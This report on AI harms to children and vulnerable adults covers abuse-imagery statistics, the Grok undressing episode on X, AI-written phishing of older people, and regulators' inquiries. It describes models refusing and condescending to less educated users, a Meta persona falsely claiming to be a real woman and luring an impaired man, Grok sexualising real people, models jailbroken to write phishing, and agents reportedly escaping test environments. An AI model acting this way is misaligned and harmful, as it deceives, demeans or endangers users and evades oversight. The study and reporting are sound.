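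An analyst has looked at each item and judged it criminal, so the IWF's count is good evidence that the material exists. But IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* warns that the same child can appear many times and that some creators produce large sets, which makes the count a poor guide to the number of victims. The IWF assessed 8,029 realistic AI images and videos in 2025, but only 491 reports contained any, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). That is an average of about 16 items per report, so a few large collections could shift the total.

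AI material was also a tiny part of the IWF's work. The IWF confirmed 311,610 reports of all kinds in 2025, more than 600 times the number with realistic AI material, according to child protection organisations' joint response to the UK government's consultation. The real share is uncertain because analysts cannot see what people make on their own computers or exchange in encrypted messages.

Reports from children themselves may be closer to a measure of harm. Report Remove helps under-18s in the UK get sexual images of themselves taken down. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* says the service received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 2026 reports involved illegal imagery, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery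 of themselves*. The figures rely on the children's belief that an image was fake, and some of the fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI. Reports can also rise simply because more children hear of the service.

NCMEC's figures are far larger because they count reports, most of which no analyst has confirmed as AI-generated abuse imagery. Its CyberTipline received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025. The 2025 reports break down as follows:

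| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A user put an abuse file into an AI tool, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000+ |
| A user uploaded a file and tried to generate abuse imagery with a text prompt | 30,000+ |
| A company found abuse material in training data | 12,000+ |
| A user generated or possessed AI abuse imagery | 7,000+ |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000+ |
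| A link to AI, but too little information to say what kind | 200,000+ |

Fewer than 2% of the reports clearly concern someone who made or possessed AI-generated imagery, though many of the unclear reports may as well. Another version of NCMEC's page gives the 2025 total as 1.5 million. Most of the difference comes from 1.1 million reports by Amazon's AI services that contained no actionable information. So one company's reporting practice could more than triple the national figure without any change in what offenders did.

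Reports also rise for other reasons. A company that scans its training data for the first time may report thousands of old images at once, and since October 2023 NCMEC's form has let companies mark material as AI-generated. NCMEC also points to a 2024 US law that requires companies to report online enticement and child sex trafficking. This adds to the total number of reports for all kinds of exploitation, which was 21.3 million in 2025 according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). AI-generated abuse has very probably grown, since analysts' assessments and children's own reports have risen too, but the sixfold jump in CyberTipline reports does not show that abuse grew sixfold.

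### Grok and the images on X

At the end of 2025, Grok, a mainstream chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting photographs altered to undress people. Grok had its own account on the social network X. Users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and the account would post the result publicly. From late December, many users asked it to take clothes off women and children, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually.

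*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that interest surged on 31 December after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and it posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

The journalists used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images from the first week of January and another to identify sexual images, then checked a selection by hand. At least 41% appeared to be sexualised images of women, from which they estimated a total of 1.8 million. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, included men and children in its count and found that 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January were sexualised. It applied that share to a total of 4.6 million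 images and estimated that about three million were sexualised, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows.

A third estimate is reasonably close to these, so the broad scale is fairly certain. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January, based on a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh. The *New York Times* estimate works out at about 8,300 an hour.

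The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more error. The definition matters even more, because CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so some of these images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls all 23,000 child sexual abuse material, which the sample does not establish. The legal distinction probably matters little, though, to a child whose classmates have seen such a picture.

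X responded on 8 January by restricting Grok's image creation to users who paid for premium features, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later, it said that nobody could ask Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing any longer. Futurism reported that X also promised to block users from generating such images where they were illegal. But Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account, while it then mostly ignored requests for bikinis, still put people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual content in private. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

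Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations, but Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on 19 January that the tool was still running in the US with "limited government intervention". The European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

In Britain, Ofcom acted quickly at first, opening an investigation into X on 12 January. In February it announced an audit in which its own researchers would test X and Grok, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Ofcom could not open a similar investigation into Grok's separate app and website because of a gap in the law, which the UK government now plans to close.

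Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows how slowly the case then moved. In October, nine months after opening it, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It had found that accounts without a completed age check could reach some pornography on X, a problem unrelated to the Grok reports, and X had fixed it. Ofcom had still not decided whether the Grok images, which had spread in under two weeks, put X in breach of the law. A fine could reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

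### Offences, bans and removal duties

Criminal law can punish the person who makes or keeps an image. The UK bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material whether or not it looks realistic, and it now also punishes people who adapt a model to make such material or supply such a model to others. Developing one carries a maximum sentence of five years, according to Pandey. South Korea has made it a crime even to view or possess sexual deepfakes. The IWF's March 2026 summary of US law lists no specific federal offence for models that make abuse images. American prosecutors can charge people who produce the images, but one district court has held that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of wholly AI-generated material.

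Prosecution comes after the harm, and many offenders are anonymous or are children themselves. Bans on nudification tools target the supply instead. The EU added a ban to its AI Act, which took effect in the first week of December 2026, and UK ministers have promised an offence covering nudification apps. Defining a nudification tool is difficult. A ban limited to apps designed to undress people would miss Grok, a general-purpose product that also did it. If a ban covers any system that can produce such images, companies need to know how good their safeguards must be, since users will get round some of them.

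Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or better enforcement of the rules it has. Better enforcement could help with the publicly posted images, because the Digital Services Act already required large platforms to assess and reduce this kind of risk. But platform law mainly covers what spreads on a platform, while a ban on the tool can also cover images that people could make in Grok's app or on its website without posting them.

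The third approach is to make platforms take images down. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including realistic AI fakes, of an identifiable person without their consent. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty.

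The removal duty helps victims who don't know who made the picture, but they still have to find it first, and it can spread through a school within the 48 hours that platforms have to remove it. Civil liberties groups have objected that people could use false requests to get lawful material removed, because a platform that fears a penalty has little reason to check. The duty came too late for the Grok episode, and millions of separate requests would have been a poor way to deal with it anyway. As well as removing illegal images on request, platforms in the UK must take proportionate steps to keep users from seeing them. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

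### Downloadable models as a way round the bans

Critics of these bans say they will push people from mainstream products to downloadable models, which no company monitors. The IWF's evidence partly supports this. Offenders already prefer downloadable models. Users of some dark web forums warn each other not to use cloud services such as Grok, because a company could trace them, and some forums expel members who try. The most committed offenders switched to downloadable models before any ban, so rules for mainstream products will do little to stop them.

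The people who used Grok in January were mostly a different group. They made their requests in public, under their own accounts, after a craze that the company's owner had encouraged. Output rose fourteenfold when the idea caught on and fell when X began requiring payment, which suggests that small obstacles matter to casual users. Few of them would probably have taken the trouble to install and adapt a model. But nobody appears to have tracked where they went, and *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh's article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, says that the problem on X extended well beyond Grok.

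Some offenders use company services. NCMEC's 30,000 reports of attempts to generate abuse imagery with a text prompt include uploads that companies could see and pass on. If safeguards drove those users to private software, investigators would lose those leads. That loss has to be weighed against the images that safeguards prevent, and a company can refuse a request and still report the user.

For downloadable models, the best chance to intervene is before release, which is one reason the UK has moved to let approved bodies such as the IWF test models for this risk. After release, police can use the UK offence against people who adapt or share the models, but enforcement will be difficult because the files are easy to copy and run offline. The IWF also expects offenders' tools to improve as downloadable models catch up with commercial ones, so safeguards that only the leading companies adopt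 will protect people for a limited time.

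## Fraud, manipulation and worse answers for older, disabled and disadvantaged people

Age checks are the main policy tool for protecting children who use chatbots, but they do not protect a 76-year-old. Some adults are harmed because criminals want their savings. Others have an impairment that makes it hard to doubt a chatbot's claims, and others write in a way that leads models to give them worse answers.

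The evidence on older, disabled and disadvantaged adults is much thinner than the evidence on children. Regulators in Britain and Australia have each questioned roughly 2,000 children about chatbots, whereas the best-known test of AI-written fraud on older people had 108 volunteers. The evidence on people with cognitive impairment consists of little more than one widely reported death. Studies of whether AI gives some groups worse answers rely on invented users or machine-written prompts.

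### How AI makes fraud cheaper

A phishing message imitates a trustworthy sender to get someone to click a link, pay money or give up a password. Good ones used to take time to write, so criminals sent the same text to thousands of people, and filters could then recognise it. According to *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), a criminal can now use language models to generate thousands of different emails for almost nothing, so a filter that looks for known wording has little to match. The paper adds that the models write fluently in languages the criminal doesn't speak and can keep up a friendly conversation for weeks before anyone mentions money, which is how many romance and investment frauds work.

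AI can also tailor phishing messages to each recipient. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding, 2026) tested a tool that collected information about people online and wrote emails to suit them. The study had 101 participants. Of those sent emails that AI had produced without human help, 54% clicked, the same rate as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for the control emails. If the groups were of similar size, each had only about 25 people, but the gap between AI and control emails is wide enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The study did not focus on older people.

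Fraudsters can use voice-cloning software to copy a voice from a recording, then phone a grandparent and sound like a grandson who urgently needs bail money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints about internet crime, describes investment frauds that use AI-generated voices and videos of celebrities, chief executives and other trusted figures.

In 2025 Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters to test AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about emails, and each received one to three messages, 268 in total. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link, which took them to a page explaining the study. According to the Reuters story, reprinted in Carrier Management (2025), five of the nine different messages drew clicks. Meta AI had written two of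 those five, Grok two and Claude one.

A rate of 11% would be very profitable for a criminal who pays almost nothing per message. But the figure is imprecise. With only 108 people in the study, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. The figure may also be too low, since the volunteers knew to expect emails from a study. The researchers did not test younger people or emails written by humans, so the result can't show that older people are easier to fool, or that AI fools them better than a practised fraudster would. People who click also don't always lose money. One man who clicked, a retired doctor aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real fraud, but his bank had declined the payment.

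### What older people lose

Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025, 59% more than in 2024, according to the FBI. They lost $3.5 billion of that to investment fraud and about $1 billion to fake technical support. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $352 million, or less than 5% of the total.

The true share is probably a good deal higher, because victims can only report AI that they noticed, and a good voice clone is hard to notice. The FBI says that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI may be involved. But 2025 was the first year for which it recorded AI in older people's complaints, so there is no earlier figure to compare and no way to tell from these data how much of the 59% rise is due to AI.

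The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) keeps a separate count of fraud reported to it. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026) cites the FTC's October 2026 report to Congress, in which people over 60 reported losing $3 billion in 2025, up from $600 million in 2020. The FTC estimates that the real total, including unreported fraud, was between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion. The range is wide because the agency doesn't know how many victims don't report fraud, especially after large losses.

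The FBI's figures by age suggest that much of this has a simpler explanation than gullibility among older people.

| Age | Complaints, 2025 | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | about $2,000 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | about $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | about $11,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | about $18,000 |
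| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | about $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

The average loss rises with each decade of adult life, with no sudden jump at 60. Wealth follows a similar pattern, and people with more money have more to lose. Novak points out that Americans aged 62 to 80 hold about 51% of the country's wealth. This doesn't rule out declining judgement in some victims, because the oldest age band includes both healthy 62-year-olds and people with dementia.

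Losses within that band are also very uneven. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that 6% of older victims lost $100,000 or more and account for 70% of the money lost.

### A chatbot that claimed to be a real woman

Thongbue Wongbandue was a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey. Harrison Dupré's *Man Falls in Love With an AI Chatbot* reports that Wongbandue had had cognitive difficulties since a stroke at 68. In 2025 he began exchanging romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona made by Meta. It told him that it was real and repeatedly invited him to visit, according to The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm*. It also gave him a fictitious address and entry code in New York City.

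His family begged him to stay at home, but he set out late at night to catch a train. IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?* reports that he collapsed in a car park near the station, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. Reuters broke the story that August. Meta would not comment on the circumstances. A spokesperson said that the persona "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner", but this statement did not explain why the persona claimed to be a person.

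The OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents that does not represent the organisation's official views, calls the death a direct consequence of the chatbot's outputs. That is a little too simple, because he died of a fall and might have fallen on any night-time journey, though he is very unlikely to have made this one without the chatbot's invitation. His daughter found the messages afterwards, so there is good evidence of what the chatbot told him. It is not known how often chatbots mislead people with similar impairments.

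Wongbandue's case has little in common with fraud, because nobody was trying to steal from him. It also differs from a mental health crisis, in which the user may know that the chatbot is software. Freire and colleagues distinguish the human-like cues that a company designs into a system, such as a name or emotional language, from the user's interpretation of them. A warning label can change only the interpretation, and someone with a cognitive impairment may forget the label or believe the persona instead. A company can change the design for everyone without finding out who is impaired.

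### Which users get worse answers

People with little schooling or limited English could gain a lot from AI that explains things to them. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested whether they get the same answers as everyone else. The study used 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams, and compared the model's answers with and without a short description of the user before the question.

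On the questions about misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 all did worse when the user was described as having less education or imperfect English, and worst when both applied. The differences were smaller on the science questions, and GPT-4's were too small to rule out chance. Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it had no description of the user. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44% of its refusals to less educated users. In one reply, the model said the question seemed to lie outside the user's experience of life in a small village.

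Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that part of the cause is the same training on human ratings that makes models sycophantic. Raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their mistakes, and the model may then learn to give such answers to people who seem uninformed. However, few people introduce themselves to a chatbot with a short biography, and a model wrote most of the study's descriptions, which may have exaggerated the stereotypes. Chatbots with memory make the set-up less artificial, because they can build up a similar description of a user over months.

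Most people reveal their background through the way they write. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared how models respond to these cues with how they respond when users state their background outright. The study asked two small downloadable models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests came from a user who said he was Black, Singaporean or white, and others were written in African American or Singaporean English. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black. They hardly ever refused requests in dialect, and their answers to these were slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text, though also more negative about subjects such as politics and religion. Similarity to Wikipedia is a crude measure of quality, and one slangy line of instructions is very different from real speech.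 Even so, the result suggests that some of the worse treatment comes from users stating their identity.

Less fluent requests seem to get worse answers. In *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), a model translated real users' Chinese requests into English at varying levels of skill. Then 34 downloadable models answered a sample of 5,000, and another model graded the answers. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of a request's fluency, on a four-point scale, went with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality, on a five-point scale, depending on the aspect. A tenfold increase in model size went with a rise of about 0.21 points. A one-point difference in fluency therefore matters little, but if the effect is linear, a user who scores three points lower on the most important aspect gets answers about 0.42 points worse, which is twice the benefit of the larger model.

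The models did not copy users' spelling mistakes, but their answers to badly organised requests tended to be less well organised. Someone who asks for help with a job application because their English is poor may therefore get a weaker application. In the requests, the development of ideas and basic mechanics such as punctuation mattered most. Zhou and colleagues think this is because both affect how clear the request is, which would make the problem closer to misunderstanding than to prejudice. The grading model agreed only moderately with human graders.

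Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) wrote 234 ordinary questions for *AccessEval*, then altered each one to mention each of nine kinds of disability. For instance, a question about how parents can support children's education at home became one about children with vision impairments. Across 21 models, a grading model scored between 23% and 57% of the answers to the altered questions at least 5% lower than the answers to the originals. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes recommended Braille to people with hearing impairments.

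Mistakes like that are plainly harmful, but the percentages are hard to interpret because they count the answers that got worse and leave out those that got better. Random variation alone would produce a fair number of worse answers. Average scores did show a real drop for Llama-3.1-8B on visual impairment. Still, the questions were about disability, and nobody tested how the models answered disabled people.

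### Whether the gap persists in 2026

Zhou and colleagues reported the fluency gap in September 2026, so it is not limited to older models, but they tested only downloadable ones. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 experiment on the leading closed models of 2026, so it is unclear whether the current ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini still give less educated users worse answers. Testing this would take fairly few resources.

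Some current models draw the kind of inference that could lead to unequal treatment. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and found that several treated a passage's style as evidence of who had written it.

Results on dialect are mixed. In *DialectLLM* (2026), even Claude Opus 4.1 struggled to tell varieties of English apart. But *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) used transcripts of real conversation and found that a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before answering scored 0.91 out of 1 at identifying features of the dialect. Recognising a dialect could help a model understand its users or lead it to stereotype them. Neither study measured whether speakers of these dialects got worse answers.

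### Measures aimed at these adults

American federal measures for older adults mostly concern fraud. After the Stop Senior Scams Act of 2022, the FTC set up and led an advisory group of federal and state agencies, which has written guidance on how to interrupt a scam in progress. The FTC also brings cases, makes rules and runs education campaigns, and a 2017 law requires it to report to Congress every year. The FBI's Operation Level Up protects victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, whatever their age, and the FBI says it has cut potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024.

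None of these measures governs what a chatbot persona may tell a confused user, or whether a model's answers are as good for migrants as for native speakers. The EU's ban on AI that exploits vulnerability and China's provisions for older users come closer to covering Wongbandue's case.

### Whether the label is paternalistic

Many people over 60 would resent being called "vulnerable", with some reason. Competent adults are entitled to take risks with their own money and to enjoy a chatbot's company. The label also describes the group poorly. In 2018 older adults were the least likely to report losing money to fraud, although their median loss was higher, according to Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Says Protecting Older Americans is One of Its "Top Priorities"*. Those figures predate AI-written fraud, and shame may have kept some victims from reporting their losses.

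Research on unequal answers strengthens the objection, because it shows that models may answer less helpfully when told about a user's background. Claude 3 Opus withheld answers from people it had been told were uneducated, and the models that Haq and Saldías tested refused more requests from a man who said he was Black. A chatbot that stores its user's age could similarly evade questions from an 80-year-old who needs full answers about medicines or investments.

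The objection is much weaker against rules for products. Adults lose very little if personas are barred from claiming to be human or inviting them to an address, and such a rule could have protected Wongbandue without anyone having to assess his mind. Checks on large payments restrict people, but banks can apply them to customers of any age, and a check on six-figure transfers would not affect most older customers. But it would miss victims who lose their savings in many smaller payments.

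Some people are too impaired to weigh a chatbot's claims at all, and some paternalism toward them is hard to avoid. Whether it is justified depends on how much the particular person can understand, and age is a very poor guide to that.

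## How governments find out what is going wrong

No government keeps a register of harmful chatbot conversations. Ministers and regulators learn about them from companies, testers, researchers and families who sue, each of whom sees only part of what happens. Companies publish some figures voluntarily, as OpenAI did on suicidal users, but they choose which figures to release and when, unless a regulator issues an information order.

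### The FTC's study of companion chatbots

On 11 September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sent orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions: Alphabet (Google's parent), Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025). The commissioners voted 3–0 to use section 6(b) of the FTC's founding law, which allows broad studies with no specific law enforcement purpose, so a company can receive an order without being suspected of anything. The seven do not include Anthropic or smaller companion services such as Replika and Chai.

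The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to file answers sworn to by one of its officials. Most answers had to go back to January 2022. For each age group, the FTC asked for the hundred most popular characters, how common sexually themed replies were, and monthly figures for how many minutes a day people spent with the chatbot, at the median and at the 75th and 95th percentiles. It also asked how the company had decided whether minors could receive such replies.

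These percentiles would show how much heavy users differ from typical ones, which OpenAI's published average for teenagers cannot show. But OpenAI says fewer than 2% of teenagers have chats of more than three hours. If that is right, most of that group is probably above the 95th percentile, the highest percentile in the FTC's figures.

The questions about rejected safeguards may be the most useful. Companies had to list the protections they had considered or tested, including any meant for particular age groups, and explain why they had rejected some. Testing the finished product can reveal that a safeguard is missing, but only the company's records can show that a manager knew about the problem and decided not to fix it.

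The public may see little of this detail. The FTC reports confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so a parent might learn that some companies rejected a safeguard but not which ones. The agency appears to have published no findings by early December 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) warned at the start that staff often need years to obtain the answers, review them, write a report and get approval to release it.

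The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, in June 2026 that data was already arriving and that he expected to publish "sometime next year". He said such studies usually take about five years, and that he had picked few companies so that the study would not describe an industry that had since changed. The industry is already changing. Character.AI, for example, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. State legislators have acted without waiting for the study's findings, and by June 2026 more than 35 states had introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots.

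Ferguson also wants to understand the market before he brings enforcement cases against chatbot companies. That is a reasonable way to avoid bad cases, but it makes the delay more harmful, because the products stay on sale while the FTC studies them.

The FTC presented its inquiry as a study of children and teenagers. In February 2026, US senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) wrote to the agency about chatbots, citing both the order and the Reuters story about the retiree whom a Meta persona had invited to New York. The order could help with cases like the retiree's too, since the FTC asked for most usage figures for all users as well as by age group. But a breakdown by age can't identify users with a cognitive impairment.

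In the summer of 2026, the FTC opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies that is separate from the companion study. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* linked the investigation to growing concern about whether advanced models could harm people, and mentioned incidents in which AI agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

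### Australia's notices to four companion services

Australia's regulator, eSafety, published a report much faster. On 16 October 2025, it sent legal notices to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, four companion services popular with Australian children. It asked how the companies were meeting the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, a set of standards for online services. Companies that fail to answer face civil penalties, and eSafety can publish summaries of their answers. It published its report in March 2026, five months after sending the notices.

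eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports companies' answers to questions about July to September 2025, covering age checks, staff, training data, filters and responses to self-harm. Unlike the FTC, eSafety named each company beside its answers. The table gives some of these answers, along with the share of 10-to-17-year-olds in eSafety's survey who had ever used each service.

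| Service | Children who had used it | Safety staff | Sent users to help when it detected self-harm | Later change in Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 5% | 37 | Yes | Age checks, and no chat for under-18s |
| Chai | 1% | 6.5 | No | No free access |
| Chub AI | 0.4% | 0 | No | Withdrew |
| Nomi | 0.3% | 0 | No | Promised further age checks |

None of the four had robust age checks. They relied on app store ratings or users stating their own age. Before it withdrew, Chub AI showed Australians who searched for certain companions a message saying that the law restricted some content in their country and adding "Please use a VPN" (software that hides a user's location). Nomi suspended people for seven days if they repeatedly tried to generate child sexual abuse material, which eSafety considered inadequate.

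eSafety did not test any of these answers, and Chai's show why that matters. According to the findings, Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm. Yet Chai also told the regulator that it switched such conversations to a different model, which provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". The two accounts may describe different months, since Chai was introducing new safeguards at about that time. A few test conversations could probably have shown which was true of the product on sale.

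A legal order can compel a company to hand over what it knows, but the companies eSafety questioned had not measured how well their safeguards worked. eSafety asked how often their detection tools made mistakes, and none of the published answers contains a number. Chub AI had no error rates. Nomi had stopped recording some and did not know others, Chai described its rates only as high, medium or low, and Character.AI said its monitoring did not produce such figures.

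Counts of complaints can also be misleading. Over the three months, Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm material and Nomi confirmed two. Character.AI has far more users, which explains much of the gap. But Nomi had seven employees and nobody dedicated to safety, so its low count could also mean that few users knew where to complain or that nobody had time to check the reports.

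eSafety lists the companies' later changes as positive developments since they received the notices. The dates make it hard to credit the notices with all of them. eSafety's own findings date Chub AI's block on Australian users to 1 October 2025, two weeks before the notices went out, although the company may have heard from the regulator earlier. Chai reported that it had stopped free access as of 8 March 2026. New Australian codes on age-restricted material, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million, took effect the next day. The prospect of enforceable rules may have done more than the questions did.

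The four services also reach few children. Far more children use assistants such as ChatGPT. The companies that make the main assistants did not receive the notices, though several of them received the FTC's orders.

### What government researchers can see

Governments can also collect evidence themselves, without asking companies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the government's technology department, is best known for testing whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its Societal Resilience team studies what happens after people start using these models. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* lists four priorities for the team: emotional dependence, fraud and crime, overreliance on AI in critical decisions, and instability in the financial system. The first two concern the people most exposed to these harms.

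The team collects data from the web, runs experiments on how people use AI, and funds outside researchers. It is meant to give the government risk assessments and to work out which groups are most at risk and which safeguards work in practice. AISI acknowledges that there is not yet reliable data on how people use advanced AI and what effects this has.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, contained AISI's first large result on this subject. In a survey of about 2,000 UK adults, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, 8% did so every week and 4% every day. Most used general-purpose assistants rather than companion products. The yearly figure is roughly five times what one would estimate from Ofcom's figures on adults who turn to AI for conversation, probably mostly because the questions were worded differently. Someone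 who once asked ChatGPT how to word an apology might count in AISI's survey but not in Ofcom's. The daily figure is the better guide to how many people might be at risk.

AISI also studied outages at a companion service. In a Reddit community of more than two million people, users described anxiety, low mood and disturbed sleep when the service went down. Studying outages is clever because they cut everyone off at once, whatever state they are in, while ordinary changes in use can themselves result from loneliness. But people chose whether to post, so the evidence misses users who weren't bothered enough to do so. AISI surveyed only adults, and it could not tell how many of the people posting were children.

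Testers can also try the products directly, as Singapore's media regulator did with its simulated users in crisis. This is the most direct check on what companies say, and a government can test a public product without anyone's permission. These tests show what a chatbot can do to a vulnerable person, but they don't measure how often this happens.

### Why testing for abuse imagery was a crime

Most testers could not legally run this kind of check for child sexual abuse material. The UK bans making or possessing such images, including AI-generated ones, so a tester who asked a model for one and got it would have committed an offence, even if the purpose was to fix the model.

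Developers could test indirectly, for example by checking whether a model would produce adult pornography and whether it could draw children. Models can combine the two, so a tester who found both abilities knew there was a danger, but could not lawfully check whether the safeguards would stop a determined user. The IWF and the police usually found out after release, from the images that offenders had made.

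In November 2025 UK ministers proposed a legal exemption through an amendment to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. It lets the government authorise testers, including AI developers and child protection bodies such as the IWF, to check whether a model can generate child sexual abuse material. The tests can also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Because a successful test produces an illegal image, ministers promised that experts would help design rules for keeping the material secure and supporting the people who have to see it.

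The scheme makes testing lawful but not compulsory. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, argued that developers should have a duty to use it, since the companies least interested in safety are the least likely to volunteer. Testing before release is also limited for downloadable models, because someone can later adapt one with pictures of a real victim. Authorised testers could try this themselves and report how easy it is, but they can't test every version that offenders make.

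### What the scientific reviews leave out

Governments get much of their overview of frontier AI from the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues. The 2026 edition, published in February, does not recommend particular policies. It treats sexual deepfakes as malicious use and discusses companion chatbots under human autonomy, meaning people's ability to think and act for themselves. It finds mixed evidence on companions, with some studies linking heavy use to loneliness and others finding no effect or a benefit.

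A University of Oxford group on child-centred AI objected that this leaves out users who are still developing that ability. Oxford CCAI's *A reflection of 2026 International AI Safety Report and Children* (2026) acknowledges that the review treats autonomy as a central concern but finds "significant evidence gaps" on how the risks affect children. The group published its own white paper to coincide with the AI summit in India.

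The criticism is fair, but it applies at least as much to the research as to the review, because Bengio and colleagues can only summarise existing studies. Few of the strongest studies include children. Deng and colleagues, for example, accepted only adults and excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, partly to avoid harming people by asking about sensitive conversations. These precautions protect participants, but they leave researchers knowing the least about the people governments worry about most.

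Studying children directly is also difficult because researchers usually need a parent's consent, and the children at highest risk are the least likely to get it. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, add that children may withhold sensitive information if nobody can promise them confidentiality. For example, a 13-year-old whose mother has to sign a consent form may well not tell the interviewer about a romantic relationship with a chatbot.

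### What child-safety practitioners look for

In the summer of 2025, Cha and colleagues instead interviewed people who already hear such things from children: 19 social workers, therapists, psychologists and other practitioners who work with vulnerable young people. Most of the researchers were at Microsoft, which has its own chatbots. They published the results in August 2026.

The researchers began with records of real harm, including a database of child abuse and neglect cases and an online memorial to children whose deaths are linked to social media. An AI agent used these records to draft 100 messages that a child in trouble might send to a chatbot. The researchers chose 12, on subjects such as abuse, bullying, eating disorders and isolation, and sent them to LMArena, a website that returns answers from two randomly chosen models. For each message they kept two replies that differed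 noticeably, for instance because one refused to answer or suggested getting help from a person.

Each practitioner saw two or three of these messages and described how they would respond to the child. They then judged whether each chatbot reply was appropriate and whether it would leave the child better off, worse off or much the same.

They valued replies that asked about the child's circumstances, explained the risks clearly and pointed the child towards a trusted adult. They thought a chatbot should help children reach human help and should not replace it. They also found replies that contained nothing forbidden but could still do harm, for example by being dismissive or by encouraging a lonely teenager to withdraw from classmates.

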